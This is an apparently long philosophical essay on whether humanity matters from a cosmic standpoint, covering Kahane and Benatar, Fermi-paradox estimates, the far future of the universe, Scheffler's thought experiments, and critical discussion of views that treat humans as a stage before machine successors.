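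Kahane replies by imagining a device that changes the orbits of planets in faraway galaxies where life could never exist. Anyone who used it would have enormous causal power but no reason to move the planets one way rather than another. If it is pointless for Sisyphus to roll one rock up a hill forever, it is just as pointless to roll billions of them across the universe. Kahane thinks Hughes's example is attractive only because our purposes would include things like settling new planets, which would make a difference to value.

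Benatar and the American philosopher Robert Nozick hold a more plausible view, which combines power and value. They think a thing is important on some scale only if it has large effects on that scale and those effects matter. Benatar argues that nothing we do on Earth has any effect beyond it, so life on Earth has no significance beyond our planet.

According to Kahane, this argument shifts from the universe as a whole, which includes the Earth, to the rest of the universe. It also assumes that the only way to make a difference is to cause something, but a part can change the value of a whole simply by belonging to it. If a woman's pleasant life ends with a month of terrible agony, the agony makes her life as a whole much worse without affecting the years before it. Likewise, events on Earth could determine whether the universe is good or bad overall without affecting distant stars.

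Kahane adds that a wide reach usually matters only because of what lies within it. The mayor of New York City is more important than the governor of Alaska, even though the governor is responsible for far more land. And if humans spread through the galaxy, what people do now may have cosmic significance even by Benatar's standard.

Another of Kahane's examples is less convincing. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his unpublished work, and Brod refused. Kahane says that if Brod had obeyed, Kafka would have been less important than he is, but still an extraordinarily important literary figure whom nobody knew about. Many people would say he would have been a great writer but not an important one, because importance in literature usually implies influence. If Benatar insisted on using the word this way, he would have to say that the end of everything good in the universe might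 be cosmically unimportant, and it is hard to see why we should want that kind of importance.

None of this refutes Hughes's psychological claim about what frightens people. His evidence for it is a handful of literary passages and his own reactions. But he agrees with Kahane that power is worth having only for what it can achieve, and he thinks it would be narcissistic to despair over lacking it.

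### Whether anyone else is out there

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were. With so many stars in the galaxy, even a modest chance of intelligent life around each would seem to produce a crowd of civilisations, and nobody had seen any. Astronomers often estimate the number with the Drake equation:

N = R\* × f<sub>p</sub> × n<sub>e</sub> × f<sub>l</sub> × f<sub>i</sub> × f<sub>c</sub> × L

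Here N is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that we could detect. R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f<sub>p</sub> is the fraction of stars with planets, and n<sub>e</sub> is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, the fraction of those on which it becomes intelligent, and the fraction of intelligent civilisations that are detectable. L is the number of years such a civilisation lasts.

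Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor, as if we were certain of it. They illustrate this with nine made-up factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the best guesses, 0.1 for each factor, gives each star a one in a billion chance of having a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly picks each factor at random from its range, 21 per cent of the galaxies have no civilisations, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

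The greatest uncertainty in the Drake equation is how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues assume a typical rate of one origin of life per habitable planet, but with a standard deviation of a factor of 10⁵⁰. When they combine this with ranges for the other factors, the mean number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. They find a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

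These figures leave out the fact that nobody has found any aliens. Including it raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy to between 53 and 99.6 per cent, and in the observable universe to between 39 and 85 per cent. The low figures come from assuming only that astronomers have checked about a thousand stars. The high ones come from assuming that long-lived civilisations would spread, and that none has ever reached our part of the galaxy.

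Sandberg and colleagues stress that their percentages are not measurements but descriptions of how uncertain we are. Most of the chance that we are alone comes from the possibility that life hardly ever begins. If biologists found that life had started independently on Mars, that possibility would become much less likely.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. He saw no reason why the time intelligence takes to evolve should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. So he concluded that it usually takes much longer than a star lasts, and that we are a rare exception. He attributed this to a few "hard" steps in evolution, which his *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes as unlikely to happen in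 the time available.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are fairly evenly spaced, about 840 million years apart on average, which fits Carter's model. But Mills and colleagues suggest that there may have been no hard steps. The surface of the early Earth was unfit for humans and perhaps for some of the steps that led to them, so evolution may have been delayed until conditions changed. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model, not a disproof of it. If they are right, planets like ours may be likely to produce creatures like us, and humanity's share of cosmic value is probably smaller.

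The American economist Robin Hanson accepts hard steps but reaches a very different picture of the universe. If life must pass n hard steps, its chance of doing so within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, Hanson's middle estimate, a planet that lasts twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance. Some stars last about two thousand times as long as the Sun, so most advanced life should appear far in the future. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) ask why we are here so early.

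Hanson and colleagues answer that later civilisations like ours will never get the chance to arise. Some civilisations, which they call "grabby", expand very fast, visibly change the regions they control and prevent others like us from arising there. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that sees an empty sky must appear before then. Hanson and colleagues estimate the model's three parameters from observation. They use the date at which humans appeared to estimate how often grabby civilisations arise, the fact that we can't see any to estimate how fast they expand, and the history of life on Earth to estimate the number of hard steps.

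Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. We may still be the only civilisation in our galaxy. They calculate that we should expect even one other quiet civilisation in the galaxy's whole history only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations ever becomes grabby.

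If the grabby aliens' lives have value, humanity's share of the value in such a universe would be tiny. But a civilisation counts as grabby because of how it expands and changes its surroundings, whether or not its members can feel anything. If they can't, they might fill half the universe without adding any value to it.

The model also depends heavily on the number of hard steps. Hanson and colleagues say that the effective number is lower if evolution spent much of its time waiting, as Mills and colleagues propose. A lower number would make our early arrival less surprising, though it would still be somewhat surprising if planets around small, long-lived stars are habitable. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that we would notice an expanding civilisation. If machines spread through space without harnessing the energy of whole galaxies,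 then seeing no sign of them is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Searching for alien artefacts, for example in images of the Moon, might be more useful than looking only for engineering on that scale.

None of these researchers estimates exactly what Kahane needs to know, which is whether anything else in the universe has intrinsic value. They are looking for technology, but an ocean full of creatures that feel pain would also have intrinsic value, even if they never built a radio. This is less of a problem for Sandberg and colleagues, because life rarely begins in most of their empty universes. The limits of observation are a bigger problem. If space goes on forever, with planets like ours throughout it, and each planet has some chance of producing minds, however small, then other minds almost certainly exist somewhere. The cosmic standpoint includes everything, so it would have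 to include them. Humanity's share of all value could then be zero even if we are alone in everything we can observe.

### One person among billions

If everyone now alive has equal value, one person's share of the total is about one part in eight billion, and far smaller once we include the dead and those not yet born. Kahane concludes that almost all of us are insignificant as individuals even on the scale of the Earth. This would be true even if the universe contained only the Earth and the Sun. A few people, such as the Buddha and Nelson Mandela, have made a great difference to the world and, if humans are alone, to the universe as well. Everyone else makes a difference too, though a tiny one.

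The American philosopher Joshua Glasgow thinks that our cosmic unimportance should not trouble us. In *The Significance Impulse: On the Unimportance of Our Cosmic Unimportance* (2024), he argues that being especially significant would improve neither your well-being nor the meaning of your life, according to Sonoma State University's *Josh Glasgow, Professor of Philosophy, Publishes New Book*. The Japanese philosopher Masahiro Morioka examines the argument in detail in *重要な存在であることは人生に意味を与えるか* ("Does Being Important Give Life Meaning?", 2025).

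Glasgow uses "the significance impulse" to mean the wish to be a person who contributes enormous value to the world. It is not a wish for fame, since someone could satisfy it in obscurity. He thinks people who have this wish confuse the good of getting something done with the good of being the one who does it. People in poverty need help, but it needn't come from me. If Newton had not discovered calculus, the world would still have got it from Leibniz.

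Glasgow judges that humanity is important, but only a little, because humans could have been far greater than they are. They could have loved more deeply, had finer sensibilities, and perhaps even been immortal. This is compatible with Kahane's claim that we might be the most important thing in the universe, because Kahane compares humans with the other things that exist, while Glasgow compares them with what they might have been.

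Glasgow thinks being unimportant is even good for us, because it frees us from the constant pressure to choose well. Our failures matter less, and we can go to concerts, laugh and be kind to the people around us without asking whether we should be doing something grander. He doesn't think this frees anyone from ordinary moral duties.

Glasgow also denies that a more valuable project always makes a life more meaningful. An activity has to be worth something, so a man who spends his days counting the leaves on his weeds gets no meaning from it, however absorbed he is. But Glasgow thinks that once an activity passes that minimum, only the person's engagement with it adds more meaning. A devoted volunteer at a small animal shelter could then have as meaningful a life as the head of a vast charity. Morioka takes the proposal seriously but suspects that it keeps a version of the idea Glasgow rejects,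 in which more enthusiasm, rather than more value, brings more meaning.

Glasgow's example of calculus works because Leibniz could have developed it if Newton had not. If humans are the only intelligent beings in the universe, there is no one to take humanity's place. Kahane thinks being alone would therefore be a burden and a great responsibility, because it would give our efforts to avert disaster a cosmic urgency. Glasgow could accept this and still deny that any particular person must avert the disaster.

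## How long humanity and its descendants could last, and what an ending would take away

Even if humans avoid every disaster of their own making, the Sun will eventually die. How long humanity and its descendants could last depends on physics. Some people think an ending would make everything before it pointless, and others think it would only stop good things from continuing.

### How long the Earth and the stars will last

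In 1929 the British physicist James Jeans estimated that the Earth would remain habitable for about a million million years. According to an essay by the historian Thomas Moynihan in the magazine *TANK*, Jeans used one postage stamp to represent civilisation so far and pictured the future as a pile of further stamps, each representing 5,000 years, as high as Mont Blanc. In 1984 Parfit gave a much lower figure of at least another billion years. A billion years would take 200,000 stamps instead of 200 million, but it is still more than three thousand times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

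The Sun will swell when it runs out of fuel. Adams and Laughlin (1996) write in *A Dying Universe* that if its outer layers reach the Earth, friction will drag the planet inwards in about fifty years and the heat will vaporise it. The Earth may escape, because the dying Sun will lose much of its mass and its weaker pull will let the planets drift outwards. Even then, nobody could live so close to a star a hundred times as bright as the Sun is now.

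Most stars are smaller than the Sun and will outlast it because they burn their fuel more slowly. Adams and Laughlin estimate the lifetime of a small star as 10¹⁰ × M<sup>−α</sup> years, where M is its mass compared with the Sun's and α is between 3 and 4. A star with a tenth of the Sun's mass therefore lasts at least 10¹³ years, a thousand times as long as the Sun. About four-fifths of all stars ever formed have hardly begun to age.

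New stars will form until galaxies run out of gas. A simple estimate puts this 120 to 350 billion years away, but dying stars return some of their gas, and star formation slows as the gas thins out. Adams and Laughlin therefore expect ordinary star formation to end after 10¹² to 10¹⁴ years, at about the time the smallest stars burn out. They describe the later stages roughly as follows:

| Age of the universe in years | What happens |
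|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Ordinary star formation is over |
| 10¹⁵ to 10²³ | Brown dwarfs, which are too small to shine like stars, occasionally collide and form new ones |
| 10¹⁹ | Most dead stars drift out of the galaxy |
| 10³⁷ | Protons decay, and dead stars and planets dissolve |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | The last black holes evaporate, leaving mainly very weak light and a few kinds of particle |

The later rows are much less certain. Nobody has seen a proton decay, and if protons decay only by slower processes, dead stars might last for 10¹⁰⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ years. Adams and Laughlin also discuss the speculative possibility that empty space is unstable. If so, it could suddenly change to a lower-energy state with different constants of physics. This might happen tomorrow or in 10<sup>10,000</sup> years.

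### How far descendants could spread

Any descendants who outlive the Earth will have to live elsewhere. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the universe they could reach. His calculations assume the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space, makes space expand at an accelerating rate. A signal sent from Earth today at the speed of light would never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away, because the space ahead of it would expand too fast. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe.

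About three galaxies become unreachable every year. Ord nevertheless sees little reason to hurry, since a delay of a million years would lose only about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies within reach. The delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than that. Speed makes a much greater difference. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so spacecraft that averaged a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter as a light-speed signal could.

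In about 150 billion years, not even light will be able to cross from our group of 55 galaxies to the next. Descendants in different groups will then be permanently out of contact. But most of their time will still lie ahead, because some stars will shine for trillions of years.

These descendants may not be much like us. Ord thinks journeys between galaxies would be especially hard for flesh-and-blood humans, because the spacecraft would have to survive for millions of years. He adds that a civilisation's values might drift so far over billions of years that we would be tempted to say a different civilisation had replaced it.

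### Whether anything could live forever

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life might continue forever on a finite supply of energy, provided that the universe keeps expanding and cooling. A principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer helps to explain how. It holds that the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature. In a colder universe, the same thought could cost less energy. Suppose that each thought costs half as much as the one before. Measured in units of the first thought's cost, an endless series would cost:

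1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

The thinkers would have to think more and more slowly, but they would never have a last thought.

If dark energy is constant, Dyson's scheme fails. Ord explains that the accelerating expansion would produce faint radiation, which would keep the temperature from falling below about 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Each thought would then require a fixed minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply would allow only a finite number of thoughts. That number could still be around 10³⁰ times as large as the same energy would allow today, if anyone could build a computer that worked in such cold. The scheme also seems to need structures that grow without limit, but the expansion of space would pull any sufficiently large structure apart.

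Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman are more pessimistic. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), they conclude that eternal material life is implausible in any universe, whatever its dark energy is like. They leave open some exotic means of escape, such as sending information into a new "baby" universe.

Recent measurements have cast doubt on the assumption that dark energy is constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If dark energy is constant, w is always −1. Ord sets out the alternatives:

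- If w stays below −1, the expansion will eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms. Physicists call this the Big Rip, and it would happen after a finite time.
- If w stays between −1 and −1/3, expansion will keep accelerating and descendants will be able to reach only a finite number of galaxies.
- If w stays above −1/3, expansion will stop accelerating. There will be no limit on the number of galaxies they can reach, and Dyson's scheme might work.

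The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies to track how fast the universe has expanded. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) combines DESI's second set of results with measurements of the oldest light in the universe and finds a deviation of about three sigma from constant dark energy. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a deviation that large about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually want five sigma before claiming a discovery.

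*Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) reports that the same combination gave 2.6 sigma with DESI's first results and 3.1 with its second. Adding a recalibrated catalogue of exploding stars, which astronomers use to measure distances, raises this to 3.2. But *Evidence for evolving dark energy from DESI DR2 BAO* (2025) mentions several studies that found nearby exploding stars had biased the evidence in another catalogue. Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, calls the mismatch with constant dark energy mild and calculates how accurately astronomers must calibrate these stars before they can claim that w has changed.

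Even a firm discovery that w has changed would not tell us what it will do next. The DESI analysis assumes that w changes in a straight line:

w = w₀ + w<sub>a</sub>(1 − a)

Here a is the size of the universe compared with today. Suppose, with invented figures, that w₀ and w<sub>a</sub> are both −0.8. Then w was −1.2 when the universe was half its present size, and it would be 0 when the universe is twice its present size. By then, dark energy would have stopped driving the acceleration. But the line only summarises past expansion, and dark energy need not follow it in future.

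*Did DESI DR2 truly reveal dynamical dark energy?* (2025) disputes that DESI's claim is robust and recommends testing each dataset separately, but it concludes that matter, not dark energy, will probably dominate the universe in the end. In that case Ord's limit on travel would disappear. Even then, most matter might decay before our descendants reached it, or other civilisations might already have settled the galaxies around them.

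*Homo sapiens* will not last forever, whatever dark energy does. The Earth will become uninhabitable, and any people who left would have billions of years to evolve or redesign themselves. Their descendants are much less certain to end soon. The known physical limits allow trillions of years, so an early end would probably have a more local cause, such as a war. It is also uncertain whether their descendants must end at all, though Krauss and Starkman have strong reasons to think they must.

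### Whether an ending cancels what came before

Some writers think that an ending makes everything before it pointless, however far away it is. Joseph Conrad wrote in a letter of 1898 that the fate of a humanity condemned to die of cold was not worth troubling about. The American philosopher William Lane Craig, who is a Christian, argues in "The Absurdity of Life Without God" that if people and the universe simply die, it makes no ultimate difference whether anyone ever lived. The argument runs roughly as follows:

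1. One day humanity and everything it has influenced will be gone, and the universe will be much as it would have been without us.
2. Something makes an ultimate difference only if it changes how things finally turn out.
3. So nothing humans do makes an ultimate difference.
4. What makes no ultimate difference doesn't matter.
5. So nothing humans do matters.

Craig thinks life needs both immortality and God to have meaning. But the argument from endings doesn't involve God, so we can test it separately.

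The second premise can be taken as a definition of "ultimate difference", so the argument depends mostly on the fourth, which is hard to believe. Suppose two men have the same operation, but only one is given an anaesthetic. Afterwards both take a drug that removes every memory of it, and a century later both are dead. Things have turned out the same for each of them, but it plainly mattered whether the surgeon used the anaesthetic, because the man without it was in agony. The fourth premise would also mean that a genocide stops mattering once its last traces have gone.

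The argument conflates erasing value with ceasing to add to it. When a car stops, its speedometer falls to zero, but the number on its odometer stays where it was. Similarly, if v(t) is the value of what happens in year t, the total value of history up to year T is:

V(T) = v(1) + v(2) + … + v(T)

After humanity and its descendants are gone, the total value of everything that has happened stops growing, but it doesn't shrink. An empty universe contains nothing good to add to the total and nothing bad to subtract from it.

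Even if only the present exists, it is still true that past people lived and that their lives went well or badly. The victims of the Black Death are gone, but it is true that they suffered, and it would remain true even if nobody were left to know it. This is a reply to the objection that the past no longer exists, so its value doesn't either.

An early ending would still be harmful. If humanity died out next year, it would lose everything good that would otherwise have happened over the following trillions of years, as well as the lives cut short. Nagel's point that a distant future can't be what makes the present matter doesn't reduce that loss.

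Permanence matters more when the success of something now depends on what happens later. Suppose a couple spend thirty years saving a language, and a week after they die an epidemic kills the last people who speak it. Their companionship and their pleasure in the work were still good, but they didn't achieve what they most wanted. If the value of their work depended partly on its success, the epidemic made the work worth less, even though it changed nothing in their lives. Kahane accepts that something's value as an end could in principle depend on facts outside it.

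Religious hopes can have the same structure. Augustine compared the world to an oil press that sorts good souls from bad, and he was certain that justice would be done in the end. If the universe runs down before its worst wrongs are put right, that hope fails, however much good came first. I think this is the strongest form of Craig's worry, because it doesn't require all value to vanish.

Most human aims require the future to last only for a while. A vaccine succeeds if it protects people who would otherwise have fallen ill, even if no people are left in a billion years. Only an endless aim, such as a love that never dies, is bound to fail in a universe where everyone eventually dies. People with such aims have something to mourn, but it doesn't follow that their other aims are pointless.

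### Scheffler on the people who come after us

In his doomsday thought experiment, the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine humanity ending much sooner. You know that you will live a long, normal life, but that thirty days after your death a catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, will kill everyone else. According to Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Scheffler expects this knowledge to cause grief and despair, and to make many of your projects seem worthless. A researcher, for instance, might see little point in starting work on a cancer treatment that will take forty years to develop.

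The asteroid would kill your children and friends, which is one reason for despair. Scheffler's infertility thought experiment, which he borrows from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, removes this reason. Everyone lives out a normal lifespan, but nobody can have more children, so humanity slowly dies out. Scheffler thinks people would still lose heart. He concludes that much of what we value now depends on other people living after us, including strangers who don't yet exist.

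According to Danaher, the doomsday case suggests that people care about more than their own experiences, since the asteroid changes nothing that you live to see. It also suggests that valuing something involves wanting it to last. Scheffler adds that we wouldn't be satisfied by a pill that made us falsely believe humanity would continue. So we want later people to exist, and don't just want to feel confident that they will.

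All this relies on how we imagine we would react, and Danaher admits that readers who don't share the reactions are unlikely to be persuaded. Even if most people would lose heart, it wouldn't follow that their activities had lost their value. In an infertile world, easing the pain of one of the last patients would be as worthwhile for a nurse as it is today, however gloomy she felt.

Many people know that the Sun's death will make the Earth uninhabitable, but few stop working because of it. This is consistent with Scheffler's argument, because the cancer researcher needs there to be patients in forty years, not billions of years from now. Scheffler's cases show how much we rely on the next few generations, but they give little support to the idea that humanity has to last forever.

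Depending on later people in this way doesn't make us only a means to their ends. The cancer researcher works partly for the sake of future patients, but that doesn't show that her life has no other value. In other cases, what we are doing requires later people to carry it on. A runner in a relay needs someone to take the baton, but she isn't running just to serve the next runner. Likewise, someone who teaches a traditional craft takes part in something that began before her and that she hopes will continue after her.

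Danaher, by contrast, argues that we have reason to make sure someone comes after us because it would make our own lives more meaningful now. His argument rests on later people's usefulness to us, though he says that what happens to them matters too. He also thinks that our successors needn't be human and could be artificial beings with similar values.

If humanity had value only as a means, each generation would be worth something only because of what it did for the next. The last generation would have nobody to benefit, so it would be worth nothing. The generation before it would have served only something worthless, so it would be worth nothing either, and so on back to us. Since there will probably be a last generation, all of history would be worth nothing. Anyone who thinks future lives are worth making possible must therefore believe that some lives are good in themselves. If future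 lives are, it is hard to see why ours wouldn't be, just because we came earlier.

### The hope that value will arise elsewhere

According to Moynihan, people assumed for most of Western history that nothing of value could be lost for good. Aristotle thought that each art and science had probably been developed as far as possible many times, and had perished each time. If so, others would rediscover whatever people forgot. In 1686 the French writer Bernard Fontenelle claimed that new stars replace the ones that disappear, and concluded that no species could go extinct. Others thought that if humanity died on one planet, it would reappear on another.

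In Moynihan's account, physics helped end this hope. In 1865 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius introduced entropy, a measure of how much energy is no longer available to do useful work. The total energy stays the same, but less and less of it is useful, so new stars can replace old ones for a very long time, but not forever.

Moynihan finds a late trace of the old hope in a 1958 debate about nuclear war. Bertrand Russell argued that even a worldwide victory for totalitarianism would be better than a war that killed everyone, because people can recover from tyranny but not from extinction. The American philosopher Sidney Hook found it strange to speak of a duty to people who don't exist, as if millions of souls were waiting to be born. He added, "If there are such souls, they may perhaps become embodied elsewhere." Moynihan replies that it is closer to theology to trust other planets to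 make up for our losses than to care about future generations.

But Hook was surely joking, since he had just said he didn't believe in such souls. His serious objection was that nobody is harmed by never being born, so we can't owe it to anyone to make sure there are future people. Sidgwick would have disagreed, since he thought that from a utilitarian point of view, allowing human extinction would be the greatest conceivable crime. The American writer Jonathan Schell called the loss of all future generations a "second death", distinct from the deaths of people alive at the time.

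Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the war with survivors, because only the war that kills everyone would destroy the whole future of civilisation. He pointed to the progress people might make in art, science and ethics, as well as to how long civilisation could last. A person who agrees with Hook that nobody is harmed by not being born could still care about what civilisation might achieve.

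People who hope that value will arise elsewhere may be partly right, since an infinite universe would almost certainly contain other minds. But those minds would exist anyway, so something would make up for our extinction only if it allowed someone to exist who otherwise wouldn't.

If humans die out, another intelligent species might arise in the galaxies they would have taken over, according to Hanson's model. One might also evolve on Earth, which has perhaps a billion habitable years left. A second intelligent species on Earth is unlikely if Carter is right that evolving intelligence takes several "hard steps", each very improbable in the time available. It is more plausible if, as Mills and colleagues suggest, there were no hard steps.

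If another species replaced us, how much it made up for our loss would depend on what we wanted to preserve. It might rediscover calculus, which would be no worse for having new discoverers. But it would be very unlikely to produce the same songs or languages, and it couldn't restore the years lost by people killed in a nuclear war.

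## Whether the universe is heading somewhere, with humanity as a stage

Fontenelle expected nature to replace whatever it lost with more of the same. A bolder hope is that nature replaces what it has with something better. Matter formed stars, stars made the ingredients of planets, life began on at least one planet, and some living things learned to think. If this history has a direction, then humanity may be one stage in it, and not the last. The argument runs roughly as follows:

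1. The universe shows a trend towards greater complexity, greater intelligence or faster use of energy.
2. The trend will continue past human beings.
3. Whatever continues the trend is better than what came before, or at least deserves our support.
4. So humanity's worth lies in passing the trend on.

The first two premises, if true, would make humanity a temporary stage. The conclusion is that humanity is also a mere means, and only the third premise, which is about value, could support this. Some people who hold such views think the universe has a purpose, while others appeal only to evolution, economics or physics.

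### Versions with a purpose

The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin gave the best-known religious version in *The Phenomenon of Man*, published posthumously in 1955. He thought matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex. In his account, life had spread over the Earth, and human thought was now spreading over life as a further layer, which he called the noosphere. He expected minds to draw together until they converged on God at the "Omega Point", and he urged people to work towards this. Lupisella, in *Cosmocultural Evolution*, groups him with thinkers whose God appears mainly at the end of cosmic evolution, as a result of the intelligence that evolves within the universe. But Teilhard also believed Omega already exists and draws evolution towards itself. He thought union with God would make each person more fully themselves, so he didn't regard human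 beings as a means to be discarded.

Nagel, an atheist, has described each of us as "a part of the lengthy process of the universe gradually waking up". Milem (2022), in *The Universe Waking Up*, traces the idea to what Nagel calls the Platonist view. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), Nagel suggested that, in addition to the laws of physics, there may be principles by which things happen "because they are on a path that leads toward certain outcomes", such as conscious organisms. He proposed this as a way to explain minds, not as guidance on how to act.

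Milem thinks we can keep the idea of the universe waking up without any such principles. Humans are products of the universe and are conscious of it, so through them the universe has some consciousness of itself, even if they arose by accident. Milem adds that this describes what people are already doing, and that they can decide for themselves what it is worth. Someone who sees the universe as a place of pointless suffering may think it would have been better if it had never woken up. In Milem's version, a girl who looks at Saturn through a telescope has already helped the universe wake up, whether or not anything more intelligent comes after her.

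In *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023), the British philosopher Philip Goff argues that some constants of physics lie within the narrow range that allows life, and that this would be an enormous coincidence if the universe had no tendency towards anything valuable. Because there is so much suffering, he doubts that a perfectly good and all-powerful God is responsible. He prefers the idea that the universe has goals built into its laws, or is itself a mind. He also thinks people can make their lives more meaningful by contributing to the universe's purpose.

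But Goff has to judge that life is valuable before he can treat the fact that the universe allows life as evidence of purpose. If the constants had to be just right to produce a certain shape of dust cloud, few people would infer that the universe was aiming at it. So life's value can't come from the purpose that Goff infers from that value. And even if the universe aims at life, the constants are no evidence that it aims at something beyond human life.

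In *Purpose in the Universe* (2015), the New Zealand philosopher Tim Mulgan argues that the universe has a purpose to which human beings are irrelevant. He combines arguments that others use for God, such as the argument from the constants, with arguments that others use for atheism, such as those from the amount of evil and the size of the universe. On this view, humanity isn't even a stage on the way to what the universe is for. Mulgan recommends an austere morality based on objective values, but he doesn't tell us to speed the universe toward its purpose.

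### Forecasts and advice without a purpose

Other writers expect machines to succeed us but don't mention a designer. Some of them are only making a forecast. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote that humans could become "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade into an evolutionary tree branch". A bootloader is a small program that prepares a computer for its main program and then, as Arena Magazine explains, has no more work to do. Altman called this outcome a guess and hoped to avoid it. He thought the best case was probably for humans and machines to merge. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he wrote in May 2026 that his company wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them".

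Calling humanity a bootloader nevertheless adds a judgment to the forecast, that humans are only a means to what comes next. A programmer writes a bootloader to load something else, but nobody designed humanity. Someone who accepted all of Altman's forecast could instead call humans the parents of digital intelligence, and few people think parents are worth only what their children achieve.

In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted that AIs would spread through the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, because most resources are in space and humans are badly suited to it. He called human civilisation "an important step (but not the last one)" towards higher complexity. *God Is Dead So They Are Building a New One* (Romero, 2023) quotes him telling an audience in 2012, "Be content with that little role in the grand scheme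 of things." In TelecomTV's *Moonshot* he even says that the universe "wants" to take its next step. Taken literally, that would attribute a purpose to the universe, as Goff does, but Schmidhuber's reasons concern sunlight, robots and competition.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he recommended helping evolution along. Evolution is blind, he wrote, but humans can see a little way ahead, and he argued for nudging it "in the direction of further improved vision". In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), the takeover is gentle at first. Taxes on robot companies fund a pension for everyone on Earth, in what he calls "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". Meanwhile, machines and former humans redesign themselves in space until they have turned ordinary matter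 into "fine-grained purposeful thought".

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, argues in a single sentence of the abstract for his 2026 talk *The future of AI* that AI is a major stage the universe was bound to reach, and that people should therefore meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that from "the point of view of the universe" there are four great stages: dust, stars, life and designed entities.

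Sidgwick used the same phrase, "the point of view of the universe", differently, to mean a way of weighing one being's good against another's. From that point of view, we would have to ask how well things go for both the designed entities and the people they succeed. Sutton's four stages give the order of events but don't include that comparison.

The effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, wants technology and markets to advance as fast as possible. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), both pseudonyms, set out its basis in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They claim that physics favours civilisations that capture more and more energy, and they want to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up. They have no particular loyalty to biological life. They come closest to asserting the whole argument, because they treat a trend in physics as a guide to action.

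### Whether complexity keeps rising

For most of the history of life on Earth, all organisms were single cells, and now some are as large and complex as elephants. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that evolution need not push life towards complexity for this to happen. Life had to begin about as simple as a living thing can be, so it could spread only towards greater complexity.

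In an invented example, sixteen lineages start at level 1, the lowest possible level of complexity. In each period, half the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 1, where the other half stay because they can't go lower.

| Periods | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
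| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |

The average more than doubles and one lineage reaches level 5, although nothing favours going up over going down. Level 1 still has the most lineages at the end, much as bacteria still far outnumber animals. Real lineages also go down, as tapeworms did when they lost the gut their ancestors had.

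Gould's argument doesn't rule out that evolution sometimes favours greater complexity. Large brains have evolved separately in apes, crows and dolphins, and the British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks that evolution was always likely to produce intelligence. But if the rise in complexity is mostly drift away from a minimum, it gives us little reason to expect any particular lineage, including ours, to keep becoming more complex.

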